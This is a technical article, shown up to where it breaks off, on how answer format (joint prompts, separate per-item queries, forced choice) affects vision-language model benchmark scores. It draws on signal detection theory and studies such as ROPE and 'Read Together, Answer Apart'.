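In a two-way forced choice, the observer sees one image that matches and one that does not, and picks the one with more evidence. It is right when the matching image's evidence minus the other's is positive. This difference averages d', and its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1 because both amounts vary, so accuracy is Φ(d'/√2). For d' = 1, a two-way choice is right 76% of the time and a yes/no answer 69%, because the two-way choice draws on two pieces of evidence.

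With m images, the matching one must beat all the others. If its evidence is x, each of the others falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give a version that also covers curves of unequal width. In that case the best rule is to pick the image with the highest likelihood ratio (how much more probable its evidence is if the image matches than if it does not), which need not be the one with the most evidence.

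The formulas give these scores for an unbiased observer:

| d' | One yes/no answer | Choice of 2 | Choice of 4 | Choice of 6 | Six yes/no answers, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% | 76% | 35% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 66% |

At d' = 1, changing only the answer format moves the score between 11% and 76%. A single yes/no answer scores 69%, which is lower than the 83.3% from always answering no on six images with one match. The observer could raise its accuracy on those images to at most 84% by moving its criterion, but it would then miss 87% of the matches. Plain accuracy is therefore a poor way to score polls in which most correct answers are no.

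Forced choice can also be biased, because a model may favour the first image or the letter A. Lesmes and colleagues note that such a preference inflates accuracy when the correct answer is in the favoured position. Evaluators can balance the positions so that a fixed preference is not mistaken for perception, but the preference still lowers the overall score.

### Turning separate answers into one choice

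Suppose a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (a d' of about 2.6). The evaluator asks it about each of six images separately, one of which matches. The model has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each of the five distractors, so it rejects all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of sets, it says yes to at least one distractor. How much this matters depends on how the evaluator combines the answers.

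- **List every yes.** The list is exactly right in 53% of sets (0.9⁶).
- **Pick one yes at random.** If several images receive a yes, the evaluator chooses among them by lot, and if none does, among all six. This finds the match 71% of the time.
- **Pick the highest probability of yes.** This finds the match 88% of the time, the same as a six-way forced choice, because only the order of the images matters and a shared bias towards yes or no cancels out.

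The third rule works only if the evaluator has access to the model's token probabilities and those probabilities rise as the evidence gets stronger. If the program reads only the word, a confident yes and a hesitant yes are tied. The evaluator should decide in advance how to break ties, since always choosing the first image would inflate scores on a test that often puts the match first.

None of these rules works well if the set may contain no match. The first can return an empty list, but it can also return several images, and the other two always pick something. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes a rule for experiments in which a person or animal must report where a signal appeared, or that there was none. The observer picks the location whose evidence exceeds its threshold by the most, or reports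 no signal if no threshold is exceeded.

In the six-image example, this rule finds the match 84% of the time. When no image matches, it still picks one in 47% of sets, because any of the six images can cause a false alarm. Reducing that to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per image, and the stricter threshold would lower the hit rate from 90% to about 67%. A threshold that suits a single image can therefore be too lenient for a set, so evaluators should account for set size when choosing it.

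### What a joint prompt adds, and where independence fails

A joint prompt lets the model compare the images directly, and it can include the fact that exactly one image matches. An evaluator who has the probabilities from separate queries can use that fact afterwards by picking the image with the highest probability, but no rule for combining the separate answers can replace the direct comparison.

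When the format guarantees that one image matches, a model can also pick it by ruling out the others. Sridharan and colleagues point out that an observer who detects signals well at one of two locations can likewise choose the other whenever the first seems empty, and so score well at the second without detecting anything there. A correct joint choice is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognised the match than a correct yes is.

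In a joint answer, one error can make the whole set count as wrong. Polling the images one at a time confines an unreadable reply to one image, but a single wrong verdict still fails the set if the evaluator requires all six to be correct.

All these predictions for sets assume that errors on different images are independent, as does Sridharan and colleagues' model. Real errors often occur together. If the description is vague or the distractors resemble one another, a model that wrongly accepts one distractor is likely to accept others. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false match among five distractors is 41% if errors are independent, 10% if the model always accepts either all five or none, and 50% if it never accepts more than one. Separate queries stop one answer from influencing the next, but errors can still occur together because the images are related or the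 same weakness in the model affects several of them. In a joint reply, the answers can also affect one another, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones as input.

Sensitivity depends on the distractors. When Rayeed and colleagues tested models on pairs of different animals that looked alike and pairs of photographs of the same animal that looked different, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d', meaning they answered yes more often for different animals than for the same one. If the distractors in a six-image set were chosen that way, picking the image with the highest probability of yes could do worse than picking at random.

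## Experiments that ask about five objects at once or one at a time

A reply about several objects can lose points because the parser cannot read it, because one answer affects the next, or because the model detects less when it has to look for several things. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these causes with a benchmark called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks models about the same five objects in four ways. Its queries about one object at a time extend POPE from yes/no questions to naming objects.

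In one example, red boxes mark a fork, a knife, a whisk, a lemon and a jar on a table. The prompt lists 15 possible classes, starting with apple, orange, banana, lemon and pear. LLaVA-7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro both replied with those five words in that order. The reply follows the required format, but only its fourth answer is correct, because the fourth object happens to be a lemon.

GPT-4V called a whisk a fork, but answered yes when asked whether the image contained a whisk. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of asking about several objects at once, because the yes/no question supplies the word "whisk". In ROPE's comparisons, the model always has to name the object itself.

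### The four conditions

The images come from MSCOCO and ADE20K, another collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues kept images with at least five objects from 50 common classes, leaving out objects whose box covers less than 1% of the image. They drew a thin, numbered red box around each of the five objects. The model must choose each object's class from the list of 50, so a random guess is right 2% of the time.

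The four conditions are:

- In the free joint reply, the model names all five objects at once and must follow the template "obj1: <class1>, obj2: <class2>" and so on, without extra words.
- With the template forced, a program writes "obj1:", the model fills in a class, the program writes "obj2:", and so on. The model's own earlier answers stay in the text. Chen and colleagues call this student forcing.
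- With correct answers supplied, the program also replaces each earlier answer with the right one before the model names the next object. This is called teacher forcing.
- With separate queries, the model gets five independent prompts, each asking for the class of one numbered object and nothing else.

The gain from forcing the template estimates how much format failures lower the score. The further gain from supplying correct answers estimates how much earlier mistakes lower it. Any remaining gap to the separate queries should come from asking about five objects together. However, the experiments lack a useful condition that forces the template on separate queries. Those queries also use free replies, so a model can break the format there too.

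The table gives accuracy on "in-the-wild" images, for which Chen and colleagues picked the five objects at random. The first number in each cell is for 1,539 "seen" images, from the parts of the two collections that developers use for training. The second is for 1,172 "unseen" images from the other parts.

| Model | Free joint reply (%) | Template forced (%) | Correct answers supplied (%) | Separate queries (%) |
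|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-Grounding | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 8.2 | 22.6 / 23.8 | 11.3 / 10.3 |
| CogVLM-Chat | 12.9 / 15.6 | 25.4 / 17.2 | 28.3 / 22.8 | 30.2 / 30.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 31.3 / 30.6 | 31.3 / 30.6 | 31.5 / 31.9 | 35.3 / 34.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.5 / 27.6 | 31.5 / 27.4 | 35.0 / 35.7 | 43.1 / 42.7 |
| LLaVA-34B | 40.0 / 29.3 | 52.8 / 29.5 | 56.4 / 37.4 | 55.1 / 51.7 |
| CogVLM-2 | 21.5 / 21.0 | 37.0 / 24.6 | 37.1 / 26.7 | 21.2 / 11.1 |
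| MiniCPM-V | 34.8 / 33.0 | 31.6 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 31.9 | 27.4 / 25.6 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 8.5 / 7.8 | 9.0 / 10.3 | 10.1 / 11.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4V | 53.8 / 45.5 | – | – | 55.9 / 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 / 63.3 | – | – | 60.8 / 63.5 |

### How much of the deficit is format

CogVLM-Grounding is the clearest case of format failure. It scored 0% when it answered about all five objects at once in free form, where random guesses from the list would have scored 2%. Forcing it to follow the answer template raised its accuracy close to its score on separate queries, on both seen and unseen images. But a forced template guarantees only that the answer is readable. On seen images where all five objects belong to the same class, the model's accuracy was 13.5% at each of the five positions, as would happen if it gave every box in an image the same label.

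CogVLM-Chat is a similar case only on seen images. There, forcing the template closed 72% of the gap between its free joint replies and its separate queries, so most of its deficit seems to come from format. On unseen images, forcing the template closed only 11% of the gap. Format failure alone explains this difference poorly, because a template shouldn't be much harder to follow when the photograph is familiar.

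The seen comparison for CogVLM-Chat may also mix two sets of images. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for each of the five positions. The model's percentages for free replies and separate queries correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,539 images, but those for the forced template fit a set of 1,997 images instead. Part of the jump from 12.9% to 25.4% may therefore come from a change of images, so the unseen figures are a better guide to this model.

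LLaVA-34B and CogVLM-2 also gained much more from the forced template on seen images (12.8 and 15.5 points) than on unseen ones (0.2 and 3.7). For these two models, the percentages on seen images do fit the same 1,539 images with and without forcing. LLaVA-34B's forced figures on unseen images seem to cover only 127 images, so its gain of 0.2 points is imprecise. Still, these differences are a reason to check the result on a second set of images when using template forcing to measure format failure.

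LLaVA-7B's scores with and without the forced template differ by about 0.01 points, so it was already following the template, and format does not explain its lower accuracy on joint prompts. On unseen images, it named the first object correctly 34.9% of the time in a forced joint reply and 35.0% of the time in a separate query. For the other four objects, the joint reply scored 4 to 7 points lower than separate queries. Accuracy fell only once the reply contained earlier answers, and replacing those answers with correct ones recovered little of the loss.

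LLaVA-13B followed the template just as well but lost accuracy from the first object. In forced joint replies on unseen images, it scored 29.5% on that object, against 41.0% in separate queries. No earlier answers precede the first object, so the loss must come from the joint prompt itself, either its wording or having to handle five boxes.

Supplying correct answers closed about half of LLaVA-13B's overall gap on unseen images. This could be because its own earlier mistakes had caused further errors, or because it copied the supplied answers, which works whenever two objects share a class. Copying cannot help on "heterogeneous" images, where all five objects belong to different classes. On the fifth object in those images, LLaVA-13B scored 9.3% with its own earlier answers, 24.0% with correct ones and 21.5% in a separate query. The figures for LLaVA-7B were 10.2%, 18.3% and 18.3%. With only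 246 such images in the unseen set, a difference of two or three points means little, but both models clearly did better on the last object when the earlier answers were correct.

### When separate queries score lower

Chen and colleagues conclude that models make more errors when they have to name several objects at once, and suggest asking about objects one at a time. Four models in the table do not show this pattern on seen images.

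Yi-VL-34B scored 8.5% in joint replies and 0.2% in separate queries. Guessing from the list would score about 2%, so its separate replies must mostly have been something other than plausible class names. Polling can therefore cause format failures of its own. Chen and colleagues explain very low scores in general by saying that models without training on conversations struggle to follow instructions and tend to repeat the whole candidate list or its first entry. They do not say what Yi-VL-34B wrote. Repeating the whole list would explain a score near zero, but repeating only the first entry would not necessarily do so, because that answer is right whenever an object belongs to that class.

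The same problem makes CogVLM-2's results hard to interpret. With the template forced, it scored 37.0% on seen images, well above the 21.2% from separate queries. This could mean that it recognises objects better when asked about them together, but Chen and colleagues also note that CogVLM-2 and MiniCPM-V sometimes fail to follow the instruction. Separate queries with a forced template would distinguish the two explanations. For MiniCPM-V, they favour the first, because on inspection it recognised objects better when asked about several of the same class together.

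GPT-4o shows the most striking advantage for joint queries, scoring 71.3% on seen images against 60.8% with separate queries, but this result is probably a mistake. Its accuracy on the first object in separate queries, 61.35%, matches 719 correct answers out of 1,172, the size of the unseen set. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,539, the size of the seen set, gives that percentage. The other four positions have the same problem, as do GPT-4o's separate-query figures for the other types of image. These figures appear to come from a second run on the unseen images, entered in the wrong table. If so, 71.3% and 60.8% describe different photographs, and the only fair comparison is on unseen images, where GPT-4o scores 63.3% with joint queries and 63.5% with separate ones.

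### The repetition shortcut

A joint reply can also make a model look better than it is. When all five objects belonged to the same class, LLaVA-7B scored 90.3% on unseen images if it was given the correct answers for earlier objects, compared with 64.4% in separate queries. Its accuracy was 67.1% on the first object, 84.7% on the second, 99.8% on the third and 100% on the last two. A program that used LLaVA-7B's answer for the first object, then copied the supplied answers without using the image, would average 93.4%.

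Chen and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might learn from the earlier answers how to recognise objects in general, learn to recognise only the repeated class, or repeat the previous answer. To test these, they used images in which the first four objects belong to one class and the fifth to another (AAAAB). If the model learns to recognise objects in general, it should do better on B than in a separate query. If it learns only to recognise A, it should do about as well, and if it repeats the previous answer, it should do worse.

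| Accuracy on object B, 334 unseen images | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | LLaVA-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query | 23.4% | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Free joint reply, B last | 13.2% | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Correct answers supplied, B last | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

LLaVA-7B did not name a single B correctly when B came after four correct A's, and almost all its wrong answers were A. When Chen and colleagues put B first, accuracy was 19.2%, only 14 fewer correct images than the 23.4% from separate queries, so the drop to zero depends on B's position in the list. B is also harder to recognise than A, perhaps because it stands out less in these images. LLaVA-7B named A correctly about half the time in separate queries, so the right baseline for B is its own separate-query score.

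The drop to zero happens only with the supplied answers, which create an unusually strong pattern. Without them, LLaVA-7B still lost about ten points on B, while GPT-4V lost about four (31.4% to 27.5%) and GPT-4o less than one (54.5% to 53.6%). The two stronger models were much less prone to this error, at least in free replies.

Repetition sharply lowered the accuracy of GLaMM, a model built to link words to image regions, even when it worked only from its own answers. Chen and colleagues scored it on the classes to which it gave the highest probability, so unreadable replies could not explain its errors. In joint queries on unseen images with five different classes, it named the first object correctly 41% of the time and each of the others 7% to 9% of the time. In separate queries it scored between 49% and 54% at every position. On the AAAAB images, its joint accuracy stayed between 50%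 and 54% for the four A's and then fell to 6.3% for B, compared with 53.3% for B in separate queries. A model that mostly repeats its first answer would be expected to score this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that such models struggle with joint queries because their training data consists mainly of short captions and questions about one or a few objects.

The effect of a joint format therefore depends on which objects an evaluator groups together. On unseen images, LLaVA-7B scored 3.7 points higher in free joint replies than in separate queries when all the objects shared a class, and 5.9 points lower when they all belonged to different classes. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of group would report 39.2% for joint replies and 40.3% for separate queries, a difference of only about one point, because the two effects partly cancel.

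### Marked boxes and newer models

The red boxes are a weakness of the design, because a model can recognise an object and still fail to match it to its number. If it swaps the second and third boxes in a joint reply, both answers are wrong when the objects belong to different classes, but still correct when they share a class. Such mix-ups could explain some of the difficulty of heterogeneous images.

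Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, later tested nine models with 16 marker styles on two other tasks: judging which of two marked points was closer to the camera, and judging which points in two images showed the same part of an object. Changing only the marker shifted accuracy by up to 21%. In the distance task, Llama 4 Scout ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and below it with blue ones. The size of the marker and the position of its label usually mattered more than its colour or shape. ROPE uses a single marker style, thin red boxes with small numbers, so a model's low score may partly reflect trouble with those markers.

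GLaMM received the location of each box as a separate input, so it did not have to read marks drawn on the image. In separate queries on seen images, it scored 63.8%. LLaVA-7B, which uses the same base language model, scored 11.7% when Chen and colleagues also scored it by probabilities. Differences in training could account for much of that gap. The prompt also had a large effect, as LLaVA-7B scored 35.3% with the ordinary prompt, which lists the candidate classes. However, LLaVA-13B's wrong answers tended to be classes that appear early in that list.

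In ROPE, Chen and colleagues could not force the template on GPT-4V or GPT-4o because they could use these models only through an API (an interface for sending requests to a company's servers). For these models, the scores alone do not distinguish format failures from recognition errors. GPT-4o's joint score is high enough to rule out a failure rate like CogVLM-Grounding's, but not an occasional unreadable reply.

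All the models in ROPE date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of its four conditions on models from 2025 or 2026. Format failures still occur. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), 35% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies, and every reply from two medical models, were free text without the required tag. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest newer comparison of joint and separate questions. Across its 22 open-weight models, asking the questions together changed accuracy by between −12.0 and +6.3 points.

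## Experiments that pair each separate answer with its joint answer

ROPE compares average scores, which don't measure how many individual answers a joint prompt changes. The average stays the same if the prompt corrects as many answers as it spoils. Guo and colleagues therefore gave 22 models, with 1 to 35 billion parameters, the same questions separately and together in one prompt, then compared each model's two answers to each question.

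Their main test uses 100 scenes from Densely Captioned Images (DCI), a dataset that describes many separate regions of each photograph. They used these descriptions to build 1,597 short-answer questions, up to 16 per image, and checked the questions by hand. Most are about one region, for example an object's colour or its position relative to another object. The joint prompt contained the image, an instruction to answer each question on its own numbered line, and all the questions about that image. The separate prompt used the same wording with a single question. They also tested 14 of the models on 238 web pages with ten questions each, 300 financial tables with 20 each, and 700 photographs from GQA with five each.

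### Repair and damage

An answer counts as a repair if it was wrong when the model received the question alone and right in the joint prompt, and as damage if it was right alone and wrong in the joint prompt. The repair rate is the share of wrong separate answers that became right, and the damage rate is the share of right separate answers that became wrong.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly when they are asked one at a time. In the joint prompt, it repairs 6 of its 40 errors (15%) and damages 6 of its 60 correct answers (10%). It still scores 60, although 12 answers have changed between right and wrong. MiniCPM-V-4.6 came close to this on DCI. Its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, but its rates imply about 222 repaired and 216 damaged answers, together more than a quarter of the test.

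| Model | Accuracy on separate queries (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 38.9 | 15.4 | 23.8 | +0.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 43.9 | 24.8 | 30.8 | +0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4 | 29.8 | 14.3 | +6.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5 | 16.8 | 29.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.5 | 19.3 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8 | 20.3 | 4.7 | +1.1 |

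Each of the 22 models repaired between 15.4% and 29.8% of its errors, and weak models did so about as often as strong ones. Stronger models tended to have lower damage rates, which ranged from 30.8% for MiniCPM-V-4.6 to 4.7% for Gemma-4-31B, although InternVL3-8B is a clear exception.

If a is the accuracy on separate queries, r the repair rate and d the damage rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d.

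A model that already answers most questions correctly can gain little even when its repair rate is much higher than its damage rate, because the damage rate applies to more answers. Gemma-4-31B had already answered 76.8% of the questions correctly. It repaired 20.3% of its errors and damaged 4.7% of its correct answers, so it gained only 1.1 points (0.232 × 20.3 − 0.768 × 4.7).

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from formatting errors, since Guo and colleagues counted an empty or unreadable line as wrong. They also tested 14 models in a way that did not require a readable reply. For 1,046 questions with a limited set of possible answers, they supplied the line number and compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of the most probable wrong one. In 10 of the models, the average margin in favour of the correct answer was smaller in the joint prompt than in a separate query,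 which suggests that formatting errors do not explain the whole drop. For InternVL3-8B, the margin fell from 1.75 to 0.54.

### How much of the repair depends on the image

A repair does not prove that the model got more information from the image. Any change to a prompt can flip a low-confidence answer, and if the original answer was wrong, the new one may be right. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant Wikipedia text to yes/no questions about images. On MME, a broad benchmark of visual questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 0.1 points while 9.0% of its answers flipped. Flips were most common where the model had given "yes" and "no" similar probabilities.

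Newer closed models show the same pattern in text-only tests. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question. They collected 20 replies per question with the extra text and 20 without it, so they could subtract changes caused by random sampling. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points.

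Guo and colleagues therefore had to measure how many errors a joint prompt corrects when the other questions are unrelated to the image. They always showed the model the target image but varied the questions that came before the target question. These earlier questions were about the same image, were arithmetic and word puzzles of similar length, or were about a different photograph that the model could not see. The table gives the results from the second question onwards, pooled over all 22 models.

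| Preceding questions | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About the same image | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| Arithmetic and word puzzles | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| About an unseen image | 13.7 | 28.3 |

The repair rate after puzzles was about 70% of the rate after same-image questions, so most of the headline repair rate is poor evidence of better perception. The remaining 6.6 points are better evidence. The repair rate was higher after same-image questions than after puzzles in all 22 models, by 1.4 to 14.1 points, and the gap widened later in the prompt. From Questions 2–5 to Questions 11–16, the repair rate rose from 20.3% to 23.9% after same-image questions and fell from 17.3% to 14.5% after puzzles.

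The high damage rate after questions about an unseen photograph is harder to interpret because all the prompts in this comparison allowed the model to reply "N/A" to a question it could not answer. A model that has just replied "N/A" to several questions about absent objects may do so again when the object is present.

Questions about the same scene can also help through their wording. From "What colour is the boat beside the pier?", the model can learn that the picture contains a boat and a pier. Repair also rose for regions that overlapped little or not at all with any earlier target, from 18.6% on Questions 2–5 to 22.5% on Questions 11–16, which suggests that wording is not the only benefit. Wording could still matter for these regions, since the model could guess from a question about the pier what else the picture may contain.

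### How earlier questions help later ones

A model processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, before it writes its answers. In both stages, each token draws on the tokens before it through attention, a mechanism that sets how much each of them contributes. Guo and colleagues placed the image first, so the questions could not alter how the model encoded it. They could only alter how later text used it. Guo and colleagues explain repair and part of the damage in three steps:

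1. While the model processes the early questions, their tokens take up information from the image.
2. The tokens of a later question draw on those earlier questions as well as on the image, and their attention concentrates on the region that the question asks about.
3. When the model writes an answer, it can attend to every question in the prompt, and the questions it is not answering can interfere.

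Earlier experiments with single questions make the first step plausible. They use attention knockout, which blocks chosen connections between tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a large drop in performance suggests a blocked connection carried information the model needed. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), researchers kept the answer from attending directly to the image, and the model still reached an F1 of 0.4 because the question's tokens had already taken up visual information. When they instead kept the question's tokens from attending to the image, the model failed completely.

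Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found a similar dependence in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the image made no difference. If a question's tokens hold a partial description of the image, the model can also use that description to answer later questions in the same prompt.

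To look for this effect, Guo and colleagues measured attention in the 14 models where they could control it. At the end of each question, they divided the attention on the target region by the attention on random boxes of the same size. In every model, this ratio was 1% to 55% higher in the joint prompt than in a separate query. In a photograph of a temple, Gemma-4-12B directed 2.5% of its image attention to the correct region when a question was asked alone and 18.4% when the same question followed thirteen others.

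These measurements are only indirect evidence, because attention can shift without making an answer more accurate. Part of the shift is also unrelated to the scene, since the ratio rose after puzzles as well in five models. For Gemma-4-E4B, it rose by 51% after questions about the image and 37% after puzzles.

Guo and colleagues then blocked the earlier questions' attention to the image. Those questions stayed in the prompt, so any clues in their wording remained available, and the target question could still attend to the image. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 percentage points overall, with drops ranging from 0.07 points in Gemma-4-E4B to 4.05 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The drop grew from 1.06 points on Questions 2–5 to 2.56 on Questions 11–16, as one would expect if each earlier question contributes some visual information. When they repeated the experiment on the web pages, accuracy fell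 by 2.9 points.

This is the best evidence that earlier questions help by taking up visual information, but blocking that route undid only 24.6% of the repaired answers. The rest stayed correct without it, perhaps because of verbal clues or chance flips.

Blocking the same connections in only a few neighbouring layers at a time showed where in the model they matter. In the most sensitive layers, usually in the early to middle part of the model, the block undid 13.8% to 33.8% of a sample of repaired answers. In the last third of the layers, it undid at most 5% of the same answers. Blocking the most sensitive layers also undid at most 6.3% of answers that were right in both formats, but this comparison is less fair because repaired answers are probably more fragile to begin with. The largest drop in attention to the target began 3 to 11 layers after the most sensitive layers, which fits the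 proposed order of events.

### How other questions interfere with an answer

Evaluators can study interference separately by using the first question in a prompt. No other question precedes it, so during prefill the model processes it as it would if it were asked alone. But the model answers only after processing the whole prompt, when it can attend to as many as 15 later questions.

Across the 14 models, 127 of 1,384 first answers were right when the question was asked alone but wrong in the joint prompt. When Guo and colleagues blocked attention to the later questions while the models wrote their answers, the number fell to 61. The number of first answers that were wrong alone but right in the joint prompt also fell, from 53 to 24. Since no earlier question could have helped, the corrections that disappeared were probably due to chance.

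With the later questions blocked, the first answer should match the separate one, yet 85 of the 1,384 answers changed, 61 from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. Rounding errors in the computation could explain some of these changes. In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) put several questions about a text into one prompt and blocked them from each other in both prefill and answer writing, to reproduce separate queries more efficiently. The replies matched those from separate prompts exactly in 91.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and test, and Glavas and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to rounding. But rounding should repair about as many answers as it damages, so some other difference between the prompts, such as the line break after the question, may have contributed.

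Blocking the questions from each other throughout would prevent the repairs as well as the damage. Guo and colleagues' method, also called Read Together, Answer Apart, tries to keep the repairs. The model processes all the questions together in the usual way, but while it writes each answer, a mask blocks attention to the other questions. The method also renumbers the positions of the answer's tokens so that they directly follow those of its question. It requires no training.

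| Test | Separate queries (%) | Joint prompt (%) | Joint prompt with mask (%) | Models that gained from the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 62.8 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 12 of 14 |
| Web pages | 72.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 10 of 14 |
| Financial tables | 46.9 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 8 of 14 |
| GQA | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 5 of 14 |

On DCI, the mask recovered 70% of the accuracy lost to the joint prompt. The average gain was 1.8 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the most, at 4.7 points. In each of two more random question orders, the average gain was 1.3 points. Yet the number of damaged answers fell only from 2,028 to 1,686, so about five sixths remained. The remaining damage may arise during prefill, or from the model's earlier answers, which stay visible under the mask.

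On the other tests, the mask helped most where the joint prompt had lowered accuracy most. InternVL3-8B scored 70.4% on the web pages with separate queries, 44.1% with a joint prompt and 55.4% with the mask. The joint prompt did little harm on GQA, which has only five questions per image, so the mask had little accuracy to restore. On the financial tables, the mask lowered Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy from 45.3% to 32.8%, a drop that Guo and colleagues do not explain.

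### Why separate queries are not a neutral baseline

Polling puts no other questions in the prompt, so it avoids the damage they cause but also loses the repairs. A wrong answer to a separate query therefore does not prove that the model can't see the thing in question. The controls allow a rough estimate of how much polling misses. Same-image questions repaired 6.6 percentage points more of the errors than puzzles did. For a model that gets 36% of separate queries wrong, about the average here, this amounts to 2.4 points of accuracy, close to the 1.77 points that blocking removed. Polling probably understates what these models can detect by a small amount on average, and by more for some of them.

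Joint prompts also bias comparisons between models, because they hurt some models far more than others. InternVL3-8B beat InternVL3.5-30B-A3B by 9 points when Guo and colleagues asked the DCI questions separately, but lost by 9 when they asked them jointly. *UNICBench* (2026), a counting benchmark, puts all its questions about a text document into one prompt to save time, and describes the resulting comparison as fair. However, if damage rates vary as much there as on DCI, the ranking partly reflects how well each model handles many questions at once, even though every model receives the same prompt.

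A joint score also depends on the order of the questions. Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ViDM*, gave Qwen3.5-4B the same questions in four orders. On HallusionBench, a test for visual illusions and hallucinations, it scored 88.2% in the original order and 71.9% in reverse. On GQA, a stable total again hid many changed answers. Accuracy was between 65% and 66% in every order, but the average of each image's worst result across the four orders was 54.5%.

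Asking related questions together can raise a model's score without the model reading the image any better. *Joint Extraction Matters* (Loem and Hosaka, 2025) tested how well models extract amounts from receipts. Llama-3.2-11B gave the correct tax on 60% of receipts when asked for the tax alone, 80% when also asked for the subtotal and total, and 59% when asked for the tax and two unrelated fields. In one joint reply, the model calculated the customer's change by subtracting the total from the cash payment. This is useful for processing receipts, but a correct amount obtained this way is weak evidence that the model read the printed figure.

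The choice of format therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Separate queries test whether a model can recognise something without help from other questions, while joint prompts test how it will perform in applications that ask many questions at once. Running both and counting the answers that change from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, shows where the two formats disagree.

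Guo and colleagues' results apply to prompts with one image. When a prompt has several, the model must also avoid confusing the images, which could add other kinds of errors. Guo and colleagues also turned off thinking, the reasoning many models can write before answering. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's text tests, more reasoning partly reduced the instability, so it might reduce both repair and damage here.

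All 22 models were open-weight. The attention experiments need access to a model's internals, but counting repairs and damage requires only its replies, so evaluators could also count them for closed models. Loem and Hosaka compared the two formats on a closed model, GPT-4o, but did not pair the answers. GPT-4o extracted every requested field correctly from 79% of scanned forms with separate queries and from 97% with a joint prompt.

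## Studies with several images: one joint answer or one query per image

Guo and colleagues showed each model the same image whether they asked one question or sixteen. When a test uses several images, querying each one separately usually removes the others from the prompt. In a joint prompt for "a dog on a beach", the model sees three photographs, can compare them and writes a verdict on each. With per-image polling, it sees one photograph and writes one verdict per query, so it can't compare the photographs. If its score changes, any of these three differences could be the cause.

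### A hybrid that separates the three changes

To tell the causes apart, an evaluator can add a hybrid format that shows all the photographs but asks about only one per query.

| Format | Photographs in each query | Verdicts in each reply | Can the model compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint answer | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Hybrid | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Per-image polling | 1 | 1 | No |

Suppose a model's verdicts are correct for 60% of photographs in joint answers, 75% in the hybrid and 80% in a poll. The first two formats differ only in the number of verdicts, so writing several at once lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The remaining 5-point difference is harder to interpret because a poll removes the other photographs, which may distract the model, but also removes the chance to compare, which may help. The 5-point gain could come entirely from removing distraction, or removing distraction could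 add 15 points while losing the comparison takes away 10.

A fourth condition can separate these two effects. The evaluator keeps three photographs in the prompt but replaces the two the question is not about with unrelated ones. The model still has three images to process, but comparing them does not help it answer. Similar photographs probably distract a model more than unrelated ones, so this control may understate the harm from distraction.

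In the hybrid, each prompt must specify which photograph the question is about, and a model that mistakes the second photograph for the third can lose points that it would not lose in a poll. The hybrid also sends more images: 36 in total for a set of six photographs, compared with six for a joint prompt or a poll.

Li, Gatt and Poesio used the hybrid arrangement in their MapTask test, where the model received both maps and judged one expression per query, but they had no joint version for comparison. No study appears to have run all three formats on the same images. The evidence comes from experiments that each change one or two of the three things.

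### Joint and independent matching with reference images

One experiment that looks like a test of per-image polling changes only the number of answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reference Visual Grounding*, built a system that finds an object in a photograph from an expression such as "bottle with a black cap". The system has reference pictures of 100 everyday products, some of which look much alike. It works in three steps:

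1. A VLM writes a description of each product from a reference picture. This happens once, in advance.
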